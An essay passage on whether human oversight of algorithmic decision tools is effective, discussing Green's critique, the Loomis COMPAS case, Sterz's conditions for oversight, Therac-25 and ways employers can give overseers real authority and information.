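The researcher Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed tools. If people cannot reliably catch a tool's mistakes, the rule only makes the tool seem safer, and officials may adopt a tool they would otherwise have rejected. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, a report from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, an expert named Walter similarly says that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once a person is checking it.

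The Loomis case fits Green's argument fairly well. The court allowed judges to keep using a score that was calculated by a secret method and had not been fully tested in Wisconsin, expecting them to read the warnings and use their discretion. Green's argument shows that a government should test both the tool and its overseers before adopting it, and should not rely on officials to make up for an inadequate tool. It does not show that human oversight is useless, since some judges in Angelova and colleagues' study did improve on an algorithm.

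### Knowledge and the authority to use it

The philosopher Sarah Sterz and her colleagues propose four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, control over her own conduct, and intentions that fit her role. The Therac-25 operator in Tyler had the power to stop treatment, but she lacked access to the facts because the camera and intercom were out of order. A judge near the end of a long list of bail hearings may know what she should check but be too exhausted to do it. A manager who wants to blame the software for his prejudices has the wrong intentions, even if he knows all the relevant facts.

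Explanations and error rates only give users access to the facts, and users also need the authority to contest a recommendation. Herbert could understand exactly why the system rejected April and still be unable to help her if his employer punished managers who overrode it. If he had full authority but didn't know when the system was wrong, he could only override it at random.

In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) argue that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system. They also require at least one person who designs or interacts with the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of it. On its own, this second requirement is too weak to protect users, because a Northpointe researcher who understands COMPAS could satisfy it even if the judge who reads the scores does not understand the system.

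Overseers can also have formal authority that makes little difference in practice. Participants in the drone experiment could reject any action on their screen, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between an overseer who carries out her role and one who merely holds it. An employer who wants the first kind has to give her time to investigate, and must not treat each override as a failure to meet her targets.

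Wood and Rebera place more hope in training and character. They argue that people with experience and practical wisdom can notice morally important details that rules don't anticipate, and that such judgement is a limited resource. This is a good reason to give overseers fewer cases and more time for each. But the judges who jailed people for having an out-of-state address were also using their judgement, so an employer should check whether experienced overseers' intuitions lead to better decisions.

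Overseers can contest only the decisions they see. In one of Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' examples, a program scores job applicants' recorded video interviews and lists those who pass. A manager given this list may question anyone on it, but he never learns about good applicants the program left off. The employer could send him a random sample of the rejected interviews each month and authorize him to call some of those applicants back.
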